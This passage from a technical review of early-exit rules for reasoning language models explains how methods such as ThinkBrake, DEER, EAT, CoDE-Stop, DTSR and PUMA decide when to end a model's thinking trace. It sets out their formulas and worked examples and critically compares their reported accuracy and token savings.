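Song and colleagues' method, ThinkBrake, needs neither search nor training. It checks the end-of-thinking token only at the ends of sentences. There it takes the most probable other token, y*, and compares it with the end-of-thinking token, e. It closes the trace if

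log [p(y*) / p(e)] ≤ τ

The researchers set the threshold τ to 0.1 for most models. Since e^-0.1 is about 0.905, the rule stops the model when the end-of-thinking token is at least about 90% as probable as the most probable other token.

Suppose a sentence has just ended, "Wait" has a probability of 0.42, and the end-of-thinking token has 0.39. The log-probability margin is log(0.42/0.39) = 0.074, below the 0.1 threshold, so the rule ends the trace. Greedy decoding would have continued with "Wait", and ordinary sampling would have stopped there in 39% of runs. If the end-of-thinking token had a probability of 0.30 instead, the margin would be 0.34 and the model would continue thinking.

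The logarithm matters when the model is unsure what to write next. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.04 and the end-of-thinking token 0.01, the plain difference is only 0.03, but the log-probability margin is 1.39 because the first token is four times as probable. A variant that used the plain difference stopped far too readily, and the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GPQA-Diamond fell from 64.1% to 47.0%. With the log-probability margin, accuracy was 62.6%.

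Song and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to adding a small constant to the end-of-thinking token's score at each sentence end and then picking the most probable token. At the usual sampling temperature of 1, the constant is τ, which multiplies the token's probability relative to the others by 1.105. In the example, this raises 0.39 to 0.43, just above the other token's 0.42. The constant therefore changes which token is picked only when the end-of-thinking token is already almost as probable as the most probable token. Much of the saving over ordinary sampling probably comes from cases where the end-of-thinking token is already the most probable, because the rule always stops there, while sampling might pick another token.

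To see how much a perfect stopping rule could gain, the researchers stopped Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces at the end of every sentence and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. Across mathematics and tool-use tasks, accuracy rose by 8% on average and thinking tokens fell by 72%. This is a generous upper limit because a long trace has hundreds of sentence ends, and a question counts as solved if stopping at any one of them gives a correct answer, even if the model would have answered wrongly a sentence earlier and a sentence later.

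The rule itself saved much less. These are averages over four sets of mathematics problems and two of science questions:

| Model | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
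| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% |

Four of the six models kept their accuracy, with savings of 8% to 19%, but the two with the largest savings lost accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME 2025, although Song and colleagues had used that model to choose the threshold. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning needed a threshold of 2.5, at which the end-of-thinking token has to be only 8% as probable as the competing token, so the same margin can mean different things in different models.

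SyncThink's own stopping rule is much looser. It uses the token's rank and closes the trace when the rank is no worse than

t × e^(−0.8H)

where t is the number of tokens written so far and H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next. After 500 tokens, with an entropy of 0.5, the limit is about 335th place. With an entropy of 3 it is about 45th. The rule can therefore stop the model when the end-of-thinking token is still very improbable. It is also most lenient where the next token is easiest to predict, which may be halfway through an ordinary phrase. The formula may not be exactly what the researchers ran, since it implies that a larger constant in place of 0.8 delays stopping, while their tuning experiment found that larger values shortened the output.

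With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter distillation averaged 62.0% accuracy on four benchmarks and used 671 tokens per response, compared with 61.2% and 2,141 tokens for full reasoning. The accuracy gain came entirely from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 38.4%. Accuracy fell on the other three benchmarks, including by 2.8 percentage points on BBH. The other two models followed the same pattern, and the Llama distillation lost 5.7 points on BBH.

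The GPQA result probably reflects a weak baseline. Full reasoning did worse there than no reasoning (32.8%), and Song and colleagues measured 48.0% for the same model on the same questions. Li and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and GPQA responses averaged 5,444, so many may have reached the limit without an answer. Any rule that stopped the model in time would have improved accuracy on those questions.

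### When the inserted token doesn't end the reasoning

All these rules rely on the model to stop reasoning once the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, but often it doesn't. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that a model may keep reasoning in what should be its answer, then produce a second end-of-thinking token before writing the actual answer. They call this spurious termination.

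They tested four models on five benchmarks with two exit rules based on provisional answers. DEER stops when the model is at least 95% confident in a provisional answer, and Dynasor stops when three in a row agree. (A related kind of rule appends the end-of-thinking token and measures the entropy of what follows.) The share of responses with a second end-of-thinking token depended heavily on the model:

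| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen distillation, 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen distillation, 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The model never produced a second stopping token when it had ended the trace by itself. Second tokens became more common as the exit rule removed more reasoning. For the 14-billion-parameter distillation on MATH-500, they were rare when DEER cut less than 20% of the trace, but appeared in about 40% of responses when it cut more than 90%.

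The text before the second token looks like the reasoning that the rule was meant to prevent. On the 2024 AIME problems, this model's affected responses under DEER had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before the second token, compared with 463 tokens and no uses of "Wait" after it. Across 168 affected responses, the length of the text before the second token correlated with the number of reasoning tokens the rule had removed (0.67), and the length of the text after it correlated with the length of the model's normal answer (0.71).

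### The attention hypothesis

Koh and colleagues suggest that the model gives too little attention to the inserted end-of-thinking token. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text when it computes the next token. In each layer, several attention heads give every earlier token a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the end-of-thinking token gets very little weight, the model continues much as if the token were not there.

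The researchers tested this by adding a constant α to the inserted token's attention score in every head and layer while the model wrote its answer. Setting α to 4 multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by e⁴, or about 55, so a weight of 1% becomes about 36%. They generated each answer with and without this change from the same shortened trace, so any difference had to come from the change in attention.

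For the 14-billion-parameter distillation with DEER, the share of responses with a second stopping token fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 to 667 tokens. Boosting attention instead to the token that opens the trace, or to the one ten places before the inserted token, made no clear difference, and boosting attention to the one immediately before it made the problem worse.

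The experiment shows that more attention to the end-of-thinking token helps to end the reasoning. It doesn't establish that low attention was the original cause, because the boost could help even if something else was. In QwQ-32B, the boost reduced the rate of second end-of-thinking tokens only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model produced a second token in 60.3% of responses even when the software gave it an empty reasoning trace, so Koh and colleagues suspect that it learned the behavior in training.

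Simpler changes worked about as well. With the same traces from the 14-billion-parameter distillation, inserting the end-of-thinking token twice reduced the rate to 4.4%. Adding a sentence before the token saying that the model was about to answer reduced it to 0.1%. When a model ends its own trace, the text before the token usually sounds finished and often contains a final answer, whereas an exit rule may insert the token in the middle of an argument. The missing context could matter as much as the missing attention. Preventing the model from writing a second end-of-thinking token did not help. The model then reasoned for longer (2,189 tokens), and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%.

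The continued reasoning also improved accuracy. Among the 99 MATH-500 responses that had contained a second token, the attention boost lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. In these cases the exit rule had stopped the model too soon, and the model had finished its reasoning in the answer. Counting only the tokens in the trace therefore overstates how much the exit rule saves, because it leaves out reasoning that helped produce the correct answers.

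### What longer answers do to the savings

Koh and colleagues report thinking tokens and answer tokens separately, so we can calculate how much of each saving remains once the answers are included. The figures below compare each rule with full reasoning, averaged over the five benchmarks and without the attention boost.

| Model | Exit rule | Thinking tokens saved | All tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
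|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distillation, 1.5B | DEER | 26% | 19% | −9.2 |
| | Dynasor | 48% | 36% | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 32% | 26% | −0.6 |
| | Dynasor | 64% | 40% | −10.2 |
| Qwen distillation, 14B | DEER | 22% | 4% | −3.6 |
| | Dynasor | 45% | 14% | −2.9 |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 44% | 9% | +0.1 |
| | Dynasor | 57% | 25% | +1.1 |

In the worst case, DEER appears to save 22% of the 14-billion-parameter distillation's thinking tokens but shortens the whole response by only 4%. With the attention boost, the total saving would be 16%. The table is slightly unfair to the exit rules because answers after an early exit had a separate, more generous length limit than answers after full reasoning.

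Second end-of-thinking tokens account for only part of the extra length. Qwen3-14B's answers more than doubled in length under Dynasor, from 822 tokens to 1,786, although fewer than 3% of them contained a second end-of-thinking token. A model that has not finished working out a solution may do more of its reasoning in the answer, as Dong and colleagues' example of a DeepSeek distillation on grade-school problems suggests.

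Song and colleagues also count only thinking tokens when they report ThinkBrake's savings, so those savings may shrink in the same way. The problem could be milder for ThinkBrake because it inserts the end-of-thinking token only where the model was already about to choose it, and Koh and colleagues saw no second end-of-thinking token when the model had chosen the first on its own.

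## Exit rules based on a provisional answer

ThinkBrake and SyncThink use only the end-of-thinking token to determine when to stop. Most other exit rules interrupt the trace, request a provisional answer, and either stop if that answer looks good enough or let the model continue. These rules differ in where they interrupt and in what counts as good enough, which can be high confidence, repeated agreement, the model's own judgment, or reasoning that has begun to repeat itself.

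### Confidence in a single answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which many later papers use for comparison. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought and the start of another.
2. The software replaces "Wait" with a request for the final answer and an empty box for the model to fill in.
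3. The model writes a provisional answer of n tokens. At each position, the software records the probability of the most likely token, and it averages these to get the confidence C.
4. If C is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its response. Otherwise it restores "Wait" and the model continues.

C = (1/n) Σ maxᵥ pᵢ(v)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at position i of the answer. If the model writes 109 as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99, C is 0.96 and the trace ends.

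On four sets of mathematics and science questions, DEER shortened the responses of four Qwen distillations of DeepSeek-R1 by 30–43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026), covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks. In that version, DEER shortened traces by 19.1–80.1% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 points.

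A weak baseline explains at least part of DEER's gain in accuracy, as it probably did for SyncThink. In the first version of the paper, the 7-billion-parameter distillation scored only 24.8% on GPQA-Diamond with full reasoning, about the same as guessing, whereas Song and colleagues measured 48.0%. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can make these models repeat themselves, and capped every response at 16,384 tokens. In one of their examples, the model finds the right answer at once, keeps checking it and never gives a final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested DEER on the same distillation with ordinary sampling. DEER scored 57.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for full reasoning.

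Accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. Yang and colleagues compared DEER with full reasoning question by question. Their counts imply that on GPQA-Diamond, the 14-billion-parameter distillation with DEER missed 25 of the 103 questions it had answered correctly with full reasoning, but correctly answered 26 it had previously missed, so accuracy went from 52.0% to 52.5%. Some of this change is probably luck, because an unsure model can choose a different option each time. But on MATH-500, where guesses seldom succeed, the 7-billion-parameter distillation still missed 24 questions it had answered correctly with full reasoning and correctly answered 31 it had missed.

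Where the model is interrupted also affects length and accuracy. When Yang and colleagues interrupted the 14-billion-parameter distillation at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", its responses were 31% shorter than with full reasoning, compared with 43% shorter at "Wait", but its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%. They attribute the better accuracy to the longer stretches of reasoning between interruptions. Having fewer interruptions may also help by giving wrong answers fewer chances to pass the threshold. The traces had about 34 stretches when divided at "Wait" and 10 when divided at "Alternatively". If a wrong provisional answer had an independent 3% chance of passing at each interruption, at least one would pass in 64% of traces with 34 interruptions and in 26% of traces with 10.

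### Confident wrong answers

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, ran DEER on Qwen3-14B. On GPQA-Diamond, DEER cut token use by more than half but lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 56.0%. The model was often confident in an answer that further reasoning would have changed.

Yang and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 models were overconfident, and the notes to their *DEER* code (2025) describe two changes for these models. The first replaces the ordinary average of the token probabilities with the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n probabilities, which is more sensitive to a single unlikely token. If a model is certain of 19 tokens in a 20-token answer and gives the other a probability of 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.965, which passes a threshold of 0.95, but the geometric mean is 0.942, which doesn't.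 A single unlikely token has less effect in longer answers. In a 100-token answer with one such token, the geometric mean is 0.988, which passes.

The second change requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking token by itself after the provisional answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence and the end-of-thinking token as separate conditions on MATH-500. Confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and the token alone did better. The token seems to add information that the answer's probabilities lack, perhaps because the model learned in training when to end a trace.

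With the extra condition, DEER can save very few tokens. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, which included the condition, DEER saved only 5% of Qwen3-14B's tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy still fell from 65.7% to 62.6%. The two groups' set-ups differ in other ways, so the condition may not fully explain why one group found a saving of more than half and the other only 5%.

Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly about wrong answers, and become more so as they reason longer. Hosseini and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this: confidence in the provisional answers rose over the course of both right and wrong traces, and it distinguished right traces from wrong ones best in the early steps. Part of this change may arise because only long traces reach the late steps. Either way, a confidence of 0.95 is weaker evidence of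 a right answer late in a trace than early on, but DEER uses the same threshold throughout.

### Entropy without a complete answer

EAT, short for "entropy after" the end-of-thinking token, avoids writing out an answer. At each check, the software appends the end-of-thinking token, usually followed by a few words that introduce the answer, and computes the probabilities for the next token without generating it. It then calculates their entropy:

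H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, H is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, H is 0.17.

The rule stops the model when the entropy stops changing, whatever its level. This makes sense because a model may be sure of its answer and still have several ways to begin stating it. To measure the change, the software keeps a moving average m and a moving variance s, in which older checks gradually count for less. One common way to update them at check k is:

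mₖ = (1 − α)mₖ₋₁ + αHₖ

sₖ = (1 − α)sₖ₋₁ + α(Hₖ − mₖ)²

The constant α sets how quickly old values lose weight, and the trace ends when sₖ drops below a small threshold. Entropies such as 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 keep the variance high, while a run of values near 0.1 shrinks it towards zero.

An EAT check takes about as much computation as generating one token, and a different model can perform it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped a 70-billion-parameter Llama distillation by reading its trace, so EAT can work without access to the larger model's probabilities if the trace is visible.

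On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT saved 12–22% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. On problems that a model can't solve, the entropy may never settle, and the trace then runs to its limit. The main results on GPQA-Diamond therefore cover only questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time, which a live system can't select in advance. When Hosseini and colleagues ran EAT on four models without this selection, it saved 5–19% of the tokens and lost 2.7–4.8 percentage points of accuracy. They chose EAT's threshold from four values using only 20 AIME samples, so a better setting may exist.

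### Agreement between successive answers

A rule can also end reasoning once the provisional answer stops changing, without using probabilities. Liu and Wang's answer convergence rule compares successive provisional answers. Dynasor grew out of a certainty measure called Certaindex. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, Dynasor requests an answer at fixed token intervals and stops when three in a row agree.

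For the question about Allen's age, the number of equal answers a rule requires determines whether it returns the correct one. The successive answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, so a rule that requires two equal answers stops at token 128 with the wrong one. A rule that requires three returns the correct 109, but only at token 1,024, just 36 tokens before the model would have closed the trace anyway. Including the seven provisional answers, this rule uses between 1,052 and 1,059 tokens, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning.

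Changing the interval also changes the result. If the software asks for an answer only every 256 tokens, the answers are 99, 112, 109, 109 and 109, and the two-answer rule stops correctly at token 768. The closely spaced answers agreed on 99 only because the model had barely begun to reason. Successive provisional answers depend on almost the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate attempts at the question.

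Min and colleagues found the same problem on a large scale. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, answer convergence saved 91% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%, and the model solved none of the AIME problems. Dynasor kept accuracy at 79.7% on the same model but saved only 3% of the tokens. On Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, Dynasor reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 58.3% and used 5% more tokens than full reasoning, because the provisional answers used more tokens than the early exits saved.

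### Confidence over time

DEER stops a trace only when the model is confident, and the agreement rules stop one only when the answer is steady. Neither can end a trace that is making no progress, and such traces use many tokens. When Hosseini and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, traces that ended correctly averaged about 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000. Confidence typically rose early and stayed high in the correct traces, but often fluctuated without lasting improvement in the wrong ones.

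Their method, CoDE-Stop (Confidence Dynamics Early Stop), therefore has two ways to stop. It interrupts at "Wait" and measures confidence much as DEER does, with a threshold that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two steps. It also keeps a degeneration score and ends the trace when that score gets too high. A step i counts as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

where cᵢ is the confidence at that step. The left side is the current confidence plus its latest change, so it shows where confidence would go next if the change continued. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50, which is unstable. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 gives 0.60, which isn't, even though the confidence is lower than in the first case.

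The degeneration score at step k adds up the unstable steps so far, with more weight on early ones:

Dₖ = Σ (1 + log(Tₖ/Tᵢ))

Tᵢ is the number of tokens written by step i, and the sum covers only the unstable steps. Suppose Qwen3-4B is unstable at tokens 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. At token 4,000 the weights are 2.39, 1.69 and 1, so the score is 5.08, just under the limit of 5.3 that Hosseini and colleagues used for this model on AIME. If the next step comes at token 5,000 and is stable, the three existing weights still grow, which raises the score to 5.75 and ends the trace. Because the score never falls, a model that is unstable early has limited time to recover.

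The limit depends strongly on the model and the type of question. For Qwen3-4B, it was 5.3 on AIME and 0.9 on GSM8K. At 0.9, a single unstable step ends the trace, because every weight is at least 1. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation of DeepSeek-R1, the limit was 90.7 on AIME. Hosseini and colleagues tuned one limit per model on 80 traces from another mathematics competition, then multiplied it by the relative number of steps in each benchmark. The scaled limits worked about as well as limits tuned on each benchmark separately. But the operators of a service that receives mixed questions don't know in advance which benchmark a question resembles.

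Much of the token savings depends on the length of the trace. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights so that long traces no longer built up higher scores, the savings almost disappeared. A simpler rule, DEER with a limit of 40 steps, also reduced the tokens used on wrong traces, though CoDE-Stop reduced them more at the same accuracy.

A model can be on the right track despite a high score. In the paper's example of a degenerate trace, the model looks for the greatest four-digit number that is divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. It finds the correct number, 5694, then repeats the phrase "let me check if there" 239 times until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. Stopping the trace earlier would have given the model a chance to use the number it had already found.

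Hosseini and colleagues applied the rules to the same sets of traces. The table gives accuracy averaged over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, with the share of all tokens saved in parentheses. The savings account for the tokens spent on provisional answers.

| Rule | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Llama distillation, 8B | Nemotron, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% |
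| DEER | 77.4% (25%) | 79.6% (38%) | 64.2% (16%) | 72.0% (16%) |
| EAT | 73.6% (19%) | 78.5% (16%) | 62.5% (9%) | 70.5% (5%) |
| Answer convergence | 51.1% (62%) | 61.9% (55%) | 51.0% (45%) | 53.7% (58%) |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% (29%) | 78.1% (43%) | 63.3% (22%) | 71.3% (19%) |

None of the rules matched the accuracy of full reasoning on any of the four models. CoDE-Stop reduced token use by 3 to 6 percentage points more than DEER did, but it also lost 0.5 to 1.5 points more accuracy. These averages show that CoDE-Stop stops sooner but don't establish that it is the better rule. The paper's headline saving of 25–50% excludes the tokens used for provisional answers and weights all benchmarks equally, regardless of how short their traces are.

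### Asking the model whether it has thought enough

Xiang and colleagues' method, DTSR (Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning), has the model rate its own reasoning instead of giving a provisional answer. When a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But let me" appears and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, the software puts the original question and the trace so far into a new prompt. The same model, with thinking switched off, then rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that the reasoning is sufficient to reach the final answer. The trace ends only if the score is 100.

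On five mathematics and science benchmarks, DTSR shortened the responses of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by 32.0%, 34.9% and 28.9%. Average accuracy changed by −0.9, +0.4 and −0.1 percentage points. DEER's accuracy was 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than DTSR's on the same models. One benchmark has only 40 questions but counts as much as the others, so a single answer on it changes the average by half a point.

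The new prompt presents the trace as somebody else's work. In a variant, the software asked for the score in the middle of the model's own trace. Qwen3-14B then reached 94.2% accuracy on MATH-500 with 3,254 tokens, compared with 95.0% and 2,247 tokens for the standard version. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model judges reasoning better when it is presented as someone else's. The difference may also arise because a request in the middle of a trace is unlike anything the model saw in training, while a request to rate a text in the prompt is ordinary.

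DTSR is meant to avoid the overconfidence of token probabilities, but the score a model states can be inflated too. On MATH-500, lowering the threshold far enough reduced accuracy because the model had given high scores to unfinished reasoning. The best threshold was 100, the top of the scale, so DTSR can't be made stricter for a model that gives unfinished reasoning a score of 100.

### Reasoning that repeats itself

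A provisional answer may look ready while the model is still exploring, so Min and colleagues first check whether the reasoning is still adding anything. Across five models, they found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer, and much of this text repeated or rechecked earlier steps.

Their method, PUMA, uses a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters that turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers. They trained it to place a step close to an earlier one if it only restates or rechecks it, and further away if it makes progress. General measures of similarity would not do, since two steps can discuss the same equation while the second one solves it. PUMA then works as follows:

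1. The software compares each step with the one before and flags it as redundant if their similarity is above 0.35.
2. At a flagged step, it requests a provisional answer and computes the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
3. It requests another answer at the next flagged step. The trace ends if the first confidence was above 0.98, the two answers agree and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03.
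4. After 50 steps, several redundant steps in a row can also end the trace, provided that some earlier answer had a confidence above 0.8. Min and colleagues call this the loop breaker.

PUMA saved 26.2% of the tokens on average over five models and five benchmarks, including those spent on provisional answers. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Full reasoning | PUMA | Tokens saved |
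|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distillation, 7B | 58.0% | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3% | 64.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

The averages give each benchmark equal weight, and the largest gains came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The 7-billion-parameter distillation's score there rose from 50% to 60%, a gain of three problems. Accuracy fell for all three models on two larger benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.0 points on MATH-500 and by 0.9 to 2.7 points on OlympiadBench. These losses are small, but the claim that PUMA preserves accuracy depends partly on small tests, where a few problems can change the score substantially.

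Min and colleagues tested each part of PUMA by removing the parts one at a time on the 7-billion-parameter distillation. Without the redundancy check, PUMA prompted the model for 3.3 times as many provisional answers and saved more tokens (46.0%), but accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Removing the confidence requirement lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Repetition alone is therefore not a safe reason to stop, since a model may repeat itself because it is stuck rather than because it has finished.

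The loop breaker deals with the second case. Without it, the saving fell from 35.6% to 22.6%. In the three models Min and colleagues analysed, 53–68% of the traces the loop breaker ended gave wrong answers both with full reasoning and with PUMA. Much of PUMA's saving therefore comes from stopping early on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. CoDE-Stop is also meant to stop early on such questions.

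REFRAIN, the method in *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also detects redundant reasoning. It ends a trace when it finds a step that reflects on earlier work without adding to it. A bandit algorithm sets the stopping threshold while the system runs, without labelled examples. It tries several values and more often uses those that have worked best recently. REFRAIN cut token use by 20–55% on four benchmarks and two model families, and was at least as accurate as standard chain-of-thought prompting.

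### Code and open-ended answers

Every rule that requires a provisional answer works best when the answer is short. For a programming task, the provisional answer is a whole program, and writing one at every "Wait" can take more tokens than exiting early saves. Two correct programs may also have few lines in common, which makes it hard to test whether provisional answers agree.

Long answers also distort confidence. Much of a program is predictable once the model has chosen an approach, so many tokens have probabilities near 1, which makes uncertainty about the few that matter harder to detect. Yang and colleagues saw this with DEER and raised the threshold to 0.97 for code. With the 14-billion-parameter distillation, DEER then shortened reasoning by 62.7% on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. On the harder BigCodeBench, it shortened reasoning by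 67.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. They suggest checking only the key tokens, which would require a way to identify them.

Min and colleagues got much poorer results for DEER on LiveCodeBench, a set of 880 programming problems. DEER saved 1.6% of the 7-billion-parameter distillation's tokens and lost 2.2 points of accuracy. On Nemotron it saved 19.3% and lost 7.6 points. Dynasor used about three times as many tokens as full reasoning on the distillation and lost 8.8 points. PUMA, which requests far fewer answers, saved 18–19% on the two models and lost at most 1.5 points. They had raised its similarity threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 for code before getting these results.

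Provisional answers can use many tokens even on multiple-choice questions. For Nemotron on GPQA-Diamond, Min and colleagues report that DEER used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning, while Hosseini and colleagues report that it saved 18%. Both groups counted the tokens in the provisional answers. The results probably differ because of how the software ends each provisional answer. A model that may keep writing after it names an option can add a long explanation every time.

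DTSR needs only the model's score for its own reasoning, so the length of the answer doesn't matter. On LiveCodeBench, Xiang and colleagues shortened the responses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by more than half with little loss of accuracy. On one problem, the model rated its reasoning 50, then 90, then 100, and the response took 824 tokens instead of 10,596.

There is very little evidence on open-ended questions. Xiang and colleagues give one example, in which Qwen3-14B explains how buildings, bodies and transport would change if gravity were half as strong. The answer produced with DTSR covers the same three topics as the one from full reasoning. They did not grade the two answers, and one pair can't show whether shorter thinking usually makes such answers worse. Measuring that would require a standard for judging essays or plans, and none of these studies applies one.

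### Thresholds that do not transfer

Nearly all of these rules use a threshold that someone has to choose, and the right value changes with the model and the task. DEER needed a higher confidence threshold for code and an extra condition for Qwen3. PUMA needed a different similarity threshold for code, and CoDE-Stop's limit varied a hundredfold. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) argue that thresholds rarely transfer across models and datasets, and propose adding up evidence over the trace instead.

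An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, here roughly that the signal is showing no real change. It starts at 1, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value never exceeds 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever gets large:

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the rule stops when E reaches 20, and the chance of stopping by mistake is at most 5% over the whole trace, however often the software checks. This limit addresses a weakness of fixed confidence thresholds, where every interruption gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

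Lee and colleagues run two e-processes on the same signal. One accumulates evidence for committing to an answer, based on how far the signal is above or below its slow trend, and the other accumulates evidence for abstaining, based on the signal's direction. The method matched or beat rules with calibrated thresholds across various models and datasets, using no calibration data and the same α throughout.

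The 5% limit applies to false alarms about the signal, not to wrong answers. If the model becomes steadily more confident of a wrong answer, that is a real change in the signal, so the rule can stop there without breaking its guarantee. To limit the share of wrong answers, a rule needs examples whose answers have been checked for correctness.

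## Exit rules learned from labelled traces

The rules in the previous section compare a signal that researchers designed, such as the probability of a provisional answer, with a threshold. A learned exit rule replaces that signal with the output of a classifier. Researchers usually build one in six steps:

1. They let the model write complete traces for many questions.
2. They choose the checkpoints where the rule may stop the model, such as every token, the end of every paragraph or every "wait".
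3. They label each checkpoint "stop" or "continue".
4. They train a classifier to predict the label from information available at that checkpoint, usually hidden states.
5. They choose how high the classifier's score must be to end the trace.
6. They run the classifier while the model reasons, and insert the end-of-thinking token when the score is high enough.

The expensive work happens before the rule goes into use.

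### How the label defines "enough"

The label in step 3 determines how much reasoning the rule treats as enough. Take again the invented trace in which the correct answer is 12 and the model ends on 15, and suppose that the model also writes down each answer as it goes. Three possible labels would mark the checkpoints as follows:

| Cut | Answer | The current answer is correct | The eventual answer has appeared | A forced exit does no worse than full reasoning |
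|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | continue | continue | stop |
| 2 | 12 | stop | continue | stop |
| 3 | 15 | continue | stop | stop |
| 4 | 12 | stop | stop | stop |
| 5–7 | 15 | continue | stop | stop |

A perfect classifier for correctness would again return 12, while one trained on the eventual answer would wait until cut 3 and return 15. One trained on the last column would stop immediately and return 9, which is wrong, but the eventual answer of 15 is also wrong.

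Zhang and colleagues' exit test relies on whether answers the model has already written are correct, while TERMINATOR uses the model's eventual answer. LYNX forces an answer at each checkpoint and accepts the exit if that answer is correct. Dong and colleagues also accept an exit if full reasoning would have failed anyway.

### Locating the eventual answer

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev et al., 2026) trains a classifier to recognise that the model's eventual answer has appeared. It targets the model's own answer because the correct one may never occur in the trace, which would leave no position to label. Using the model's own answer also means the training questions need no answer key.

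A simple text search can't find the position reliably. The number 42 may turn up many times as an intermediate value before the model derives it as the answer. An expression may appear as x² in one place and x\*\*2 in another, and a program may be spread over many lines of commentary. The researchers therefore had a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, do the search:

1. It extracts the final answer from the response that follows the trace.
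2. It finds the passage where the reasoning first arrives at that answer.
3. It checks that the passage contains the answer. If not, it searches again with a list of the passages it has already rejected.

A program then converts the end of the passage to a token position. Nagle and colleagues applied this procedure to about 110,000 traces per model, three for each of roughly 37,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They estimate that generating and labelling the traces took 1,416 GPU hours.

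For Qwen3-8B, the search succeeded on 75% of the traces, and the researchers dropped the rest. The dropped traces had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the others, so the training data contains too few long traces. The researchers also checked 30 positions on harder benchmarks by hand and found a derivation of the answer before 29 of them.

### Changes around the answer

Nagle and colleagues looked for signs in the model's output that its answer had just appeared. One was token confidence, which they computed from the 20 most probable next tokens:

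C = −(1/20) Σ log p(v)

The value is high when one of the 20 tokens has nearly all the probability, because that leaves very little for the other 19. Twenty tokens at 0.05 each give 3.0, while one token at 0.981 and 19 at 0.001 each give 6.6.

The researchers aligned 3,200 traces at the point where the answer first appeared and averaged the confidence at each position. The average peaked sharply at the answer and fell immediately afterwards, where models often write "wait" or "but". Noise hides this peak in a single trace.

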